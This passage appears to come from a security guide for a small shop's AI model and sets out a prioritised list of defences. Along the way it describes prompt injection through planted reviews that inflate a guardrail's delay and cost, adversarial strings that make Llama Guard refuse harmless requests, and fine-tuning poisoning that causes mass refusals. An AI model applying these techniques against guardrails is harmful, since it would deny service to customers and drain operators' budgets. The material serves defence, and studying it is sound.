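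The choice is easier if it depends on what the customer is asking for. When the guardrail times out, the shop's assistant could still use the manual to answer a question about voltage, but pass any request involving an order to staff. Customers would wait longer for help with orders, but no goods would leave the shop without a check.

Adding another filter in front of the guardrail would not solve the problem, because a standard injection classifier gave the planted text a probability below 0.001 of being an attack. Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue that more capable guardrails produce longer loops because they follow the planted structure more closely, but their results are mixed. In the simulated shop, the attack increased the guardrail's delay about 28-fold with GPT-4o mini, but only about 7-fold with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

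#### Making a guardrail refuse everyone

An attacker can also shut out users by making a guardrail reject harmless requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found strings of about 30 characters that caused Llama Guard 3, an open guardrail model, to reject more than 97% of such requests.

In this attack, the attacker was assumed to know the guardrail's parameters and to be able to insert the string into a user's requests, for example by altering a template in the user's software. A planted review might also deliver the string. Zhang, Xiong and Mao also fine-tuned a ChatGPT model on 20 poisoned examples, after which it refused 78% of users' prompts. An output filter would not block those replies, since a polite refusal contains nothing harmful.

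A team that measures only how many attacks its filter misses would not discover either weakness. It should also test how often an attacker can make the filter reject a real customer.

### How one defence changes another

A budget has to include the cost of running the guardrail. In the simulated shop, the attack multiplied the guardrail's token use by 39 on average. If a planted review made the checking model's two verdicts 39 times as long, the coffee-machine question would cost about 10.6 cents. That would exceed the 10-cent limit for one conversation, but the shop would notice only if its program counted the checking model's cost as well as the assistant's.

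Strict quotas can lock out honest customers. If the shop identifies visitors by internet address and allows each address $1 a day, everyone in an office or student residence shares the same dollar. At 1.5 cents a question, fewer than 70 questions would use it up, and an attacker on the same network could do this deliberately.

Narrow tool permissions have fewer side effects and work against several threats at once. anas_hadidi recommends least-privilege access for 11 of the 15 alerts in the guide, although some of that advice concerns access to the AI system rather than its tools. The guide also suggests putting ordinary software between the model and its tools to check each requested action before carrying it out. This software doesn't need to identify the attack, so it can refuse an email to the wrong address whether the cause was a review, a poisoned page or a backdoor.

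### Choosing controls for the shop

The shop has a small team, rents its model, and needs an assistant that can still answer questions about orders and voltage. A sensible order would be:

1. Restrict the email tool so that the shop's own code sends order details only to the address on the order. This takes little work, adds no inference cost and limits injection, poisoning and tampering. The assistant can still give a false answer in the chat, and a changed endpoint would still receive the customer's details.

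2. Protect the API key and cap spending on the account. Stolen keys have caused the largest documented losses. The shop should use temporary credentials where the provider offers them, give developers a separate key, and let very few people change the provider's address. A thief could still use up the day's allowance and take the assistant offline.

3. Set budgets for each visitor and conversation, starting with 10 cents a conversation and counting every model involved. These also catch the shop's own faulty loops. Someone with many accounts can get around them, and a few customers with complicated questions will have to wait for staff.

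4. Control changes to the manuals. A second employee should approve any new contact details, and the program should check telephone numbers in answers against the genuine list. A false number can reach everyone who asks about a machine, and prompt filters will miss it. A wrong voltage could still get through if both employees overlooked it.

5. Keep reviews away from the model that handles orders. The map-reduce design, which turns each review into fixed labels, would do this. It can come after the email restriction, which has already removed the easiest way to steal an order. A dishonest reviewer can still earn a good label.

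6. Use the provider's safeguards against jailbreaks, and add an injection filter only if tests on the shop's own assistant show that it helps. The provider's training and classifiers need no extra work from the shop. Any added filter should have a fixed limit on its output and a safe fallback when it fails. Determined attackers will sometimes get past all of these.

7. Turn on alerts for a higher average cost per request, use of the key from a new address, and unusual tool calls. They come last because the earlier controls work even when nobody is watching. A slow attack may stay below every threshold, and a poisoned answer may not affect any of the measurements.

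Model-file verification is missing from the list because the shop has no model file to verify. If it later downloads a model to run on its own server, it should set up that check before it opens the assistant to customers.
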